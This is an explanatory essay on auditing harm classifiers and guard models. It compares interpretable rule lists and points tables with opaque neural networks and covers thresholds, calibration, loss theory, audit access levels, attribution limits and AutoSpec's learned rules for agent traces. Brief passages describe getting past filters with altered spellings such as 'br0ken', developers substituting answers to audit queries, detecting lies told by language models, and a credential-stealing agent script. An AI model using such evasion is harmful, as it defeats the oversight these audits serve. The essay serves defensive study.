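# Auditing learned harm classifiers: interpretable models compared with opaque ones

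## Harm classifiers and what an auditor asks of them

A harm classifier is a trained model that labels a text, a request or an AI agent's action as harmful or not harmful, usually by computing a score. Social networks run harm classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and replies. A harm classifier built from a language model to check prompts and replies is usually called a guard model. Volume is the main reason to automate. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) studied a single Facebook classifier using 412 million comments from three months of 2022. *Automated Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) traces the performance of such tools to trade-offs that platforms make at each stage of design and deployment.

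*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. For a harm classifier, the criteria might be a written content policy, a limit on missed threats, or the developer's own claims. How much an auditor can establish depends partly on the type of model. An interpretable model, such as a rule list or a small weighted sum, has a decision procedure short and meaningful enough for a person to follow. An opaque model, usually a large neural network, has one that a person cannot follow even with full access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

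### From input to action

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a classifier for Bangla prompts that is simple enough to trace from end to end. The program keeps the raw prompt and adds cleaned-up versions of it, with normalised characters, hints for Bangla words typed in Latin letters, and corrected spellings. It then computes a number for each run of three to six characters and each one- or two-word phrase, with rarer ones counting for more, plus a few numbers for length, punctuation and the mix of scripts. A logistic model multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sums into probabilities for "unsafe", "safe" and "safe but sensitive". The probability of "unsafe" is the score.

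The program refuses a prompt if its score is 0.43 or higher. Otherwise, it computes an uncertainty value, one minus the largest of the three probabilities, and sends the prompt to review if that value is at least 0.45. All other prompts go to the chatbot. For example, if the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the score is below 0.43 and the uncertainty is 0.60, so the prompt goes to review. Hassan and Hossain also keep a stricter setting for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts. It lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, so the program would refuse the prompt in this example.

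The threshold is a policy choice made outside the model, so a platform can raise it without retraining. The Facebook classifier that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold. If the score is also above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the user. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

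Guard models that score a reply while the chatbot is still writing it need a more complex rule. The model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) outputs a probability after every token (a word or piece of a word). A single threshold would be triggered by isolated spikes, and a rule that required a long run of high scores would miss a harmful reply of three tokens, so *HaloGuard 2.0* combines two conditions. The application then decides whether to stop the reply, replace the rest of it or send it to review. *PGuard* (2026) sets separate thresholds for each category of harm, for queries and responses, and for inputs with and without images. Because the action depends on these rules and thresholds as well as the model, an auditor's record is incomplete if it includes only the model version.

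### One comment, three classifiers

In an invented example, three classifiers classify a comment posted under a match report: "That referee needs his legs broken. We all know where he parks."

The first is a rule list, which a program works through from the top until a rule applies:

1. If the comment contains an injury word and a phrase about someone's whereabouts, label it harmful.
2. Otherwise, if it contains a slur, label it harmful.
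3. Otherwise, if it contains an injury word and "you", label it harmful.

If no rule applies, the label is "not harmful". The form of this list is modelled on a real one in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), where three rules about age, sex and past offences predict whether a person will be arrested again. The CORELS algorithm learned that list from data.

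The weighted sum gives 2 points for "broken", 2 for "know where", 1 for "legs" and −1 for "referee", since talk of referees is mostly harmless, for a total of 4. The model subtracts 3 and passes the result through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns 1 into a probability of 73%. Anything over 50% counts as harmful. The third classifier is a neural network, and it returns 97%.

| Classifier | Verdict | What stays on record | What a reader can work out by hand |
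|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Harmful | Rule 1 applied | Without the second sentence no rule applies, and the label is "not harmful" |
| Weighted sum | Harmful, 73% | Four weights and a total | Without "know where" the probability drops to 27%, and the label is "not harmful" |
| Neural network | Harmful, 97% | A score, and internal numbers if someone saved them | Nothing, short of running an altered comment through the network |

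The reason for a verdict can be readable and still be bad. "His leg is broken and the ambulance crew know where he is" triggers rule 1, and the weighted sum also puts it at 73%. A reader of either record can see the mistake and its source. The network may well classify this sentence correctly, but its score doesn't show what the verdict was based on. Not every weighted sum is readable in practice, however. The Bangla classifier has a weight for every character run and phrase in its vocabulary, whereas Rudin's example of a points-based model has five terms, each worth one point up or down.

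A neural network leaves a trace of its work in its activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer while processing an input. Nothing marks what each number represents. To build a linear probe, an engineer collects the activations for a few thousand comments with known labels and fits a weighted sum that predicts the label from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network's classification depends on it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features out of a large set, from which it can approximately reconstruct the originals. People read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it ("threat against a particular person", for instance), but the name is a guess that someone then has to check.

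Developers can also use a separate method to explain an opaque verdict after the model produces it. Such a post-hoc explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the verdict. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful. Her example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model built on race could reproduce most of the predictions and "explain" them by a factor that the original model never used. Written reasons from a guard model raise a similar doubt. The model in *SentGuard* (2026) outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe" before its evidence, so that software can act on the answer without waiting. The text of the evidence therefore cannot have shaped the answer. It may still give the right reason, but the format does not guarantee that. The rule list avoids this problem because its recorded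 reason is the computation itself.

### Counting errors

Four measures recur throughout the literature, and the Bangla test set serves to define them. It contains 204 unsafe prompts and 150 benign ones. Hassan and Hossain put the classifier's misses at about 24 unsafe prompts, which leaves 180 caught, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the benign prompts, or 30. (The counts are approximate: the published percentages fit whole numbers out of 96 unsafe and 90 benign prompts better than out of 204 and 150.)

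Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 180 of 204, or 88%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 180 of 210, or 86%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 87%. It is low whenever either is low.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. A precision of 86% is easy to reach on a test set where more than half the prompts are unsafe. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, the same classifier catches 88 of them but wrongly flags 1,980 of the 9,900 benign prompts, so its precision falls to about 4%, a drop that an auditor cannot see from a benchmark F1 alone.

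AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If three harmful comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful comment scores higher in 7 of the 9 harmful-benign pairs, so AUROC is 0.78. If all six scores are halved, AUROC is still 0.78, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the comments.

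Ranking content well, giving good verdicts at a fixed threshold and producing trustworthy probabilities are thus separate abilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a guard model called LLaDA-Guard, reports an F1 of 84.9 for it, against 84.8 for WildGuard, 83.2 for NemoGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard. These scores are close, but WildGuard and Qwen3Guard ranked worse on two measures of how close the stated probabilities come to the true labels, one of which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The comparison comes from LLaDA-Guard's developers, but the gap between the two kinds of measure does not depend on which model wins. Agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy is called calibration.

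A wide margin does not replace any of this. The margin is how far a case's score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. If the invented comment is harmful, its margin is 1, since its weighted sum is 4 and the boundary is at 3. Multiplying every weight and the boundary by ten raises the margin to 10 and the probability from 73% to 99.995%, but the verdict on every possible comment stays the same, and so does accuracy. A network can also separate its training classes widely on the wrong grounds. Rudin describes a neural network for X-ray images that had picked up on the word "portable" in the pictures, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition.

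### Five questions for an auditor

With these terms in place, most of what an auditor wants to know about a harm classifier comes down to five questions.

1. *Why this verdict?* The answer has to be faithful, in the sense above. For the rule list it is "rule 1".

2. *What change would have reversed it?* The technical term is a counterfactual explanation: a minimal change to the input that yields the opposite verdict. A user who appeals against a deletion may care about this more than about the full computation. Rudin warns that the smallest change can differ from one person to the next, and in the invented comment, too, there is more than one. Deleting "know where" reverses the weighted sum's verdict, and so does deleting "broken".

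3. *How often is the model wrong at this confidence?* No single case can settle it. The network's 97% is accurate only if about 3 in 100 verdicts at that level turn out wrong, and to find out, the auditor needs a large set of labelled cases with their scores.

4. *Does the verdict follow the written policy?* As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, people traditionally label thousands of examples under a policy and the classifier learns from the labels alone. The policy itself is never an input, so any slip between policy and labels passes into the model. Facebook's policy on violence, for instance, allows for people who make threats without meaning them. An auditor can see by reading them that neither the invented rule list nor the weighted sum has any term for seriousness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as an input next to the content, and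 write out their reasoning. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

5. *Can one error be corrected without disturbing other verdicts?* *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) supplies the measure. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the number of such cases divided by all cases. If retraining fixes 50 of 1,000 verdicts and breaks 30, accuracy rises by two percentage points and the negative flip rate is 3%.

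The effect behind that last measure is well documented for opaque models. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found negative flips in text classifiers after training on updated data, although the new models were more accurate overall. Blending the old and new weights cut the flips by up to a factor of three. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases flips occur even on samples that the model had classified with high confidence. A rule list is easier to repair because someone who adds "unless the comment mentions an ambulance" to rule 1 can search the archive for every comment the edit affects and read them all before the change goes live.

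### What the auditor can reach

Access also affects how many of these questions an auditor can answer. The standard terms for types of access come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit texts and get outputs back. This allows the auditor to resubmit altered comments to look for a change that reverses the verdict, or to run two versions of a classifier on the same cases and count the verdicts that differ. Grey-box access adds some internal information. For a harm classifier, the most useful item is the raw score, which the auditor needs to sort verdicts by confidence. White-box access covers the weights and activations, which allows the auditor to use probes and sparse autoencoders. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" for access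 to training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor needs the training labels to check whether they follow the policy that the labellers had to apply.

Terms such as "grey-box" do not have fixed meanings. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means access to logs, system prompts and records of an agent's tool calls, but not to model internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it includes a model's written chain of thought. Readers of an audit report therefore cannot tell from the label alone what the auditor had access to.

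*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's internal teams may have full access to a system, while external researchers often work from queries. Their time is also short. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

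Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur want query access to be the legal minimum because it exposes no trade secrets, allows the same test to be used on any type of model, and produces evidence that indisputably came from the system itself. They accept that some audits need more. Casper and colleagues emphasize that there are far too many possible inputs to cover with queries, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

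In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as stand-in auditors. They first gave these networks only the target model's verdicts, then added its raw score and its hidden layers one by one. More queries improved estimates of how differently a classifier treats two groups, but more access barely helped. Access made more difference in detecting a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. With verdicts alone, the stand-in auditor had an AUROC of about 0.50, equivalent to chance, however many queries it made. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

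A third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Detectors given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (AUROC 0.92) beat detectors given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer (0.90). But the advantage depended on the kind of lie in the training data. With full access and all the data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds. None of the three tasks involved a harm classifier, and the targets in the first two were tiny models with five input features, so the figures do not apply directly to harm classifiers. The result on substituted answers is still a problem for anyone who audits a moderation system by queries alone, because the audit is only valid if the verdicts they receive are the real ones.

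A published rule list removes that worry because an auditor can recompute any verdict by hand. An unpublished list doesn't allow this, and Rudin counts proprietary models as black boxes however simple they are. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. Its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it.

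## What theory says about margins, confidence and interpretable models

Developers train most harm classifiers by minimising a loss, which measures how poorly the model's scores fit the labelled examples. The choice of loss and when training stops determine whether an auditor can treat the score as a probability. Other theory concerns whether a short rule list or a points table can match an opaque network.

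### The loss function and the probability

Let y be +1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one, and let f(x) be the model's score for text x, with the decision boundary at zero. The margin is the product y·f(x), which is positive when the verdict is right and negative when it is wrong. The football comment has a score of f(x) = 1, so its margin is −1 if it is harmless.

Rudin and Carlson (2019) explain in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that gradient descent, which improves a model by many small adjustments, cannot directly minimise the number of errors, because the error count does not change smoothly with the weights. Developers therefore minimise a substitute that depends on the margin. Support vector machines (SVMs), a family of classifiers that predates today's neural networks, use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Logistic regression and most neural network classifiers use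 log loss, ln(1 + e^−margin), or its version for several classes, cross-entropy.

| Margin | Verdict | Hinge loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Wrong | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | Right | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Right | 0 | 0.0025 |

Suppose that a group of comments looks identical to the model and that a share η of them is harmful. (Labellers who disagree about the same insult produce such groups.) The model has to give all of them one score, v. For v between −1 and +1, the average hinge loss is

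η(1 − v) + (1 − η)(1 + v) = 1 + (1 − 2η)v.

If η is above one half, this loss falls steadily until v = +1. Beyond that point, the loss on harmful comments stays at zero while the loss on harmless ones keeps rising, so +1 is the best score whether η is 0.7 or 0.99.

Under log loss, the average loss is η·ln(1 + e^−v) + (1 − η)·ln(1 + e^v), which is lowest where 1/(1 + e^−v) = η. Solving for v gives the log-odds, ln(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.85 for η = 0.7 and 4.6 for η = 0.99. Applying the logistic function to this score recovers η.

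*Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (Mey and Loog, 2019) works out in general which losses allow a probability to be recovered from a model's score. The score that minimizes expected loss must be different for each probability, so that the probability can be determined from that score. The result also needs a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, because a model that is too rigid can only reach the nearest approximation.

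*Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) shows that hinge-loss scores cannot recover probabilities on any interval, however narrow. Squaring the hinge loss makes this possible, because the best score becomes 2η − 1, or 0.4 and 0.98 in the two cases above. However, it also increases the number of support vectors, the training examples that an SVM's score depends on, and an SVM runs faster with fewer of them. Under hinge loss, the share of examples that are support vectors approaches twice the lowest error rate any classifier could reach as the training data grows, so it approaches 10% when 5% error is unavoidable. Under squared hinge loss, every example with an uncertain label becomes a support vector. A blend of one third squared hinge and two thirds plain hinge recovers probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, but every example in that range becomes a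 support vector.

Some methods for coping with mislabelled training data use symmetric losses, which have the same defect as the hinge loss. This is a problem for moderation, where labellers make mistakes. A loss is symmetric if its values at a margin and at the opposite margin always add up to the same constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows that the best score under such a loss reveals only whether the chance of harm is above one half. An auditor cannot recover the chance of harm afterwards by matching scores to observed frequencies, because ideal training gives cases with a 0.7 chance of harm the same score as cases with a 0.99 chance. Real models only approximate the ideal, so their scores still vary, but the loss does nothing to make them vary with the chance of harm.

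### Why log loss still leads to overconfidence

Expected log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities, but a model trained on it can still become overconfident. A training set is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the features gets every label right. With more weights than examples, such a sum almost always exists, even if the labels are random.

In a model that separates its training data, a harmful comment with a score of 2 has a predicted probability of harm of 0.88 and a log loss of 0.127. Tripling every weight raises the score to 6 and the probability to 0.998, and lowers the loss to 0.0025. Every verdict stays the same, as in the football example when the weights grew tenfold. Because every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss on all of them. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so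 the weights keep growing for as long as training runs.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when this process is applied to a weighted sum, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are roughly a fixed vector times log t. Their size therefore grows without limit, but slowly. Doubling the size they reach after a thousand steps takes about a million steps. Their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, which is the one farthest from its nearest training example. Researchers call this an implicit bias because the training objective doesn't specify it.

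This happens because log loss has an exponential tail. An example with margin m contributes to the weight update in proportion to roughly e^−m. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the nearer one contributes about 2.7 times as much. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the margins are 10 and 20, and the nearer one contributes about 22,000 times as much. Eventually, only the few examples closest to the boundary determine the separator, as support vectors do in an SVM. On separable data, log loss therefore leads to the same direction as an SVM that must classify every training example correctly, even though log loss assigns different values to predictions of 0.7 and 0.99.

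The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the result to explain why some separators work on new data and others do not, since standard bounds on error are tighter when margins are larger. These bounds hold for new cases from the same source as the training data, and they cover a classifier's verdicts but not its stated probabilities.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes over the training data). Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, its error rate on images held back from training fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average log loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. If all the loss came from the misclassified images, the average loss per mistake would be 4.2 at epoch 50 and 13.3 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13.3 corresponds to giving the true class a probability of about two in a million. The researchers do not think the model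 is getting worse, because its accuracy improves and the rising loss reflects growing weights. They advise developers to use the error rate on held-out data, rather than the log loss, to decide how long to train.

That advice suits a developer who needs only verdicts. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can harm one who needs probabilities. In the paper's setting, the labels are noisy, so no model could predict them perfectly, but there are more weights than examples and the training set is still separable. The paper proves that training to convergence drives the log loss on new data to infinity and leaves the calibration error at or above a fixed positive level. If training stops at the right moment, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. Early stopping also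 gets close to the best possible error rate with polynomially many examples, whereas a model that fits every training label needs exponentially many for some problems.

This result assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that a true logistic model generates the labels, and real comments don't arise this way. The right stopping time also depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time and not as a usable algorithm. In practice, a developer could stop training when log loss on held-out data is lowest, or add a penalty on large weights, which Wu and colleagues show has an effect related to early stopping. An auditor can ask whether the developer monitored the error rate or the log loss, because the answer affects how far to trust a stated 97%.

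None of these theorems covers a guard model as developers build it. Soudry and colleagues prove their result for deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer whose units have stopped switching on and off. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extend the result to linear networks of any depth, which have no nonlinear step between layers, and show that it fails for losses that fall off more slowly as the margin grows. It also fails for Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, which separated the data in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues but settled on a different direction. The growth in confidence is more general than the choice of direction, because any method that drives the log loss on every training example towards zero must drive every margin towards infinity. How far the margins grow in a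 real network depends on when training stops, and has to be measured.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Calibration is a property of the numbers a model outputs, so an auditor could verify it without understanding the model. But Rudin argues that developers of high-stakes systems should build interpretable models rather than attach explanations to opaque ones.

She argues, partly on grounds of fidelity, that an explanation matching an opaque model in every case would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and someone reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

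This holds for attempts to summarise a whole model, but a single verdict can sometimes have a short and complete reason. In Rudin's lending example, a model may consist of hundreds of conditions joined by "or", far too many to take in, but an applicant who meets one of them can see that condition, which fully explains the refusal. A moderation system with 400 such patterns could similarly show a user which pattern their comment matched. For a comment that the system let through, the complete reason is that it matched none of the 400 patterns.

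Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of past offences. On such data, she writes, simple models often do as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. In a project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it brought larger gains, and the most accurate models were sparse. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO for explaining black-box predictions of loan default, interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones.

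These cases come from Rudin's own field, and she says only that she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that requires a fully opaque model. She would therefore put the burden of proof on organisations that use black boxes. Her stronger proposal would bar them from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

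Companies often reply that secrecy stops people from gaming the system. Rudin answers that a system open to gaming is probably badly designed. With a well-designed credit score, for example, people who raise their score also become better credit risks. This argument applies poorly to harm classifiers. A user who reads the rule about injury words and types "br0ken" is more likely to get past the filter, but the threat is just as serious.

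### How CORELS finds a rule list

Building an accurate short list is a hard search problem. Older methods add conditions one at a time and later prune some of them, and Rudin notes that they may end up with 200 conditions where 5 would do. If such a list performs poorly, nobody can tell whether the fault lies with the search or with rule lists as such. CORELS removes the doubt by finding the list with the lowest possible value of

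share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, adding a rule is justified only if it corrects the classification of at least 1% of the training examples.

The penalty for each rule, λ, has to be set carefully when harm is rare. If 1% of comments are harmful and λ is 0.01, an empty list that labels everything harmless has a value of 0.01, all of it from missed harm. A single rule that makes no errors also has a value of 0.01, all of it from the penalty. The developer has to set λ much lower or count missed harm more heavily than false alarms, because otherwise the best list by this measure may contain no rules.

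Trying every list would take far too long even for a small dataset, so CORELS uses theorems that rule out whole families of lists at once. The first matching rule decides each prediction, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's errors. Suppose the best list so far has 5 rules and 10% errors, for a value of 0.15, and three particular rules at the start of a list already misclassify 13% of all examples. Every list that begins with those three rules has a value of at least 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16, so the program discards all of them without evaluating any. It can also ignore every list with more than 15 rules, because the rules alone would add more than 0.15 to the value. If two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, they leave the same examples for later rules, so the program needs to keep only the one with fewer errors.

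When the search ends, nothing better is left. That is a proof about the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions from which the program could build its rules. For the people in Rudin's re-arrest example, from Broward County in Florida, the search took less than a minute and returned this list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
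3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

The three-rule list predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules. COMPAS, the proprietary score, uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data. The length of the COMPAS survey also makes data-entry mistakes likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, 73% of surveys with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, and Rudin notes that such mistakes have sometimes decided bail. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. She suspects that many judges don't know this, though such an omission would be obvious to them in the three-rule list.

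This comparison is limited because experts designed COMPAS by hand, not with a standard machine-learning method. A list that matches COMPAS matches a tool in use, but there may be better tools available. For the wider claim, Rudin relies on other studies of re-arrest, in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate across several definitions and types of crime.

A rule list has the same problem as the hinge loss. Its objective counts errors, so "predict arrest" may mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. An auditor with outcome data can estimate these probabilities by counting, for each rule, how many of the people it covered were later arrested. RiskSLIM, another algorithm that Rudin describes, deals with the problem during training. It searches for a points table that minimises log loss plus a penalty for each term, with whole-number points between −10 and 10.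 In her example, a score of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, a score of 2 means 73.1% and a score of 4 means 95.3%. The limit on points also prevents training from inflating the scores indefinitely, which can happen in a network.

### When an accurate simple model should exist

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why good lists should exist beyond this one county. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best. On a finite dataset, many models that make different predictions often score almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, at least one model in it is likely to be simple.

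Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turn this into a calculation. Their Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in a large class that belong to the Rashomon set. Suppose the ratio is one in a thousand and the class contains 5,000 simple models. If the simple models are spread through the class as a random sample would be, the chance that all of them miss the Rashomon set is at most 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. We can therefore be almost certain, without searching, that an accurate simple model exists. Another version of the argument uses the distance between models. If every complex model has a simple one nearby, and nearby models have similar losses, then some simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one.

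Nobody can compute the ratio directly for a large class of models, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr propose a practical but inconclusive sign. If several very different learning methods reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common.

An accurate model from a small class has a further advantage. Rudin and Carlson give the simplest bound from learning theory, which holds for every model in a finite class at once:

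true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where N is the number of models in the class, n the number of training examples and δ the chance that the bound fails. Suppose a developer chooses three rules from a menu of 1,000 conditions, fixed in advance. Counting the order of the rules and the labels, there are at most 16 billion such lists. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the last term is 0.036. Whichever list the developer picks, its true error is at most 3.6 percentage points above its training error, provided that new cases come from the same source. For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the same term is about 745, which is useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The network may generalise perfectly well, but this way of counting gives an auditor no assurance of it.

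Rudin welcomes the variety of models in a large Rashomon set because domain experts can pick the one they find most sensible. That variety is less appealing to a user whose comment is removed, since equally accurate toxicity models may disagree about the comment, and whether it stays up then depends on which model was chosen.

### Text has no ready-made columns

One obvious objection is that these examples come from tables. Age and prior arrests are already recorded in columns with plain meanings, but a comment is a string of characters, and a person or model must first work out whether it "mentions where the target can be found". That step may be as hard as the verdict itself. Rudin partly concedes this, naming images and speech as fields where the data come as raw features and the choice of algorithm affects performance. Rudin and Carlson likewise treat computer vision as the main field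 where deep learning leads, but they also claim that an accurate and interpretable model can almost always be found, even for deep neural networks.

The Rashomon calculation treats the simple models as a random sample, so 5,000 of them count as 5,000 separate chances of success. Rule lists over words don't fit this assumption, because nearly all of them will misread the same comments, such as threats that are quoted, sarcastic or written with altered spelling. If one list fails for this reason, the next few thousand probably fail as well. The practical sign that an accurate simple model exists is also missing wherever a language model clearly beats rule lists and weighted sums on the same texts. Such a model may still exist in those cases, but the theory gives no reason to expect one.

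Rudin answers that interpretability means different things in different fields. For images, she describes networks with a prototype layer, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. One such network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known sparrows. This explanation is faithful because the network actually computes its answer from that sum, and Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a reader can see that it counted two throats as similar but not why. A text classifier that compared new comments with known threats would have the same limitation.

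### What attributions cannot establish

If no readable model is accurate enough, an auditor might turn to feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what can be learned from these numbers. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline, such as the score of an empty text or an average score. It is linear, roughly, if, when a model adds up the scores of smaller models, each part of the input has a contribution equal to the sum of its contributions in the smaller models.

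Even when a classifier has only one input, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how a small change to that input would affect the score. Suppose the score depends only on the share of capital letters in a comment. The baseline comment has no capitals and scores 0, and the comment under review has 50% capitals and scores 2. Because capitals are the only feature, completeness requires their attribution to be 2, the full difference between the scores. In one model, the score may rise steadily with capitals, so removing a few would lower it. In another, the score may rise to 3 at 40% capitals and then fall to 2 at 50%, so removing a few would raise it. The attribution is 2 in both models, so an auditor who takes it to mean that fewer capitals would lower the score would be wrong about the second.

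The general result is that, for such methods, no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions such as whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the score, whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, and what a person could change to get a different outcome. The auditor's second question, what change would have reversed the verdict, is one of these.

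The theorems concern the worst case when the model could be any member of a rich class, one that includes functions that bend up and down freely, as neural networks can. A particular trained classifier may behave more smoothly, and attributions may then be a good guide to it, but the auditor would need separate evidence of that smoothness. The theorems do not apply to a plain weighted sum, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, and the weight has the same effect everywhere. For opaque models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which requires only black-box access.

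## Learned rules compared with language-model classifiers

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a code interpreter or a robot controller. The record of each action is more structured than a comment because it includes the tool's name, the arguments and the result. A file path or web address in it is close to the ready-made columns that free text lacks. Developers already screen agents' actions with hand-written rules, such as one that blocks any command containing "rm -rf /", which would delete everything on a disk. These rules become outdated when the developer changes the model or adds a tool. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that revises the rules from labelled examples, and compares it with a language model that judges the same behaviour directly.

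### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec works on traces, which are lists of the events in one agent session. A person labels each whole trace safe or unsafe, without having to say which event was at fault. The program describes events using predicates, which are functions that return true or false for an event. One predicate for code checks whether the action deletes files, and one for household robots checks whether the robot is close to a hazard such as a stove or a knife. Each domain has between 16 and 24 handwritten predicates. A rule combines a few of them, and a trace counts as unsafe if any rule is true of any of its events.

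The example that Ma and colleagues use starts with 25 traces, 10 unsafe and 15 safe, and a single rule that flags every network call. AutoSpec applies the rule to all the traces and collects its errors, known as counterexamples. In the first round, these include nine safe scripts that run a package manager, a program that downloads software. One predicate recognises package managers, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

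network call *and not* package manager

Precision rises to 0.75, or nine correct flags out of twelve. The second round deals with an unsafe script that the rule misses. The script steals credentials and reaches the network through a separate process, so the network-call predicate is false. AutoSpec adds a second branch:

(network call *and not* package manager) *or* (reads credentials *and* contacts an external host)

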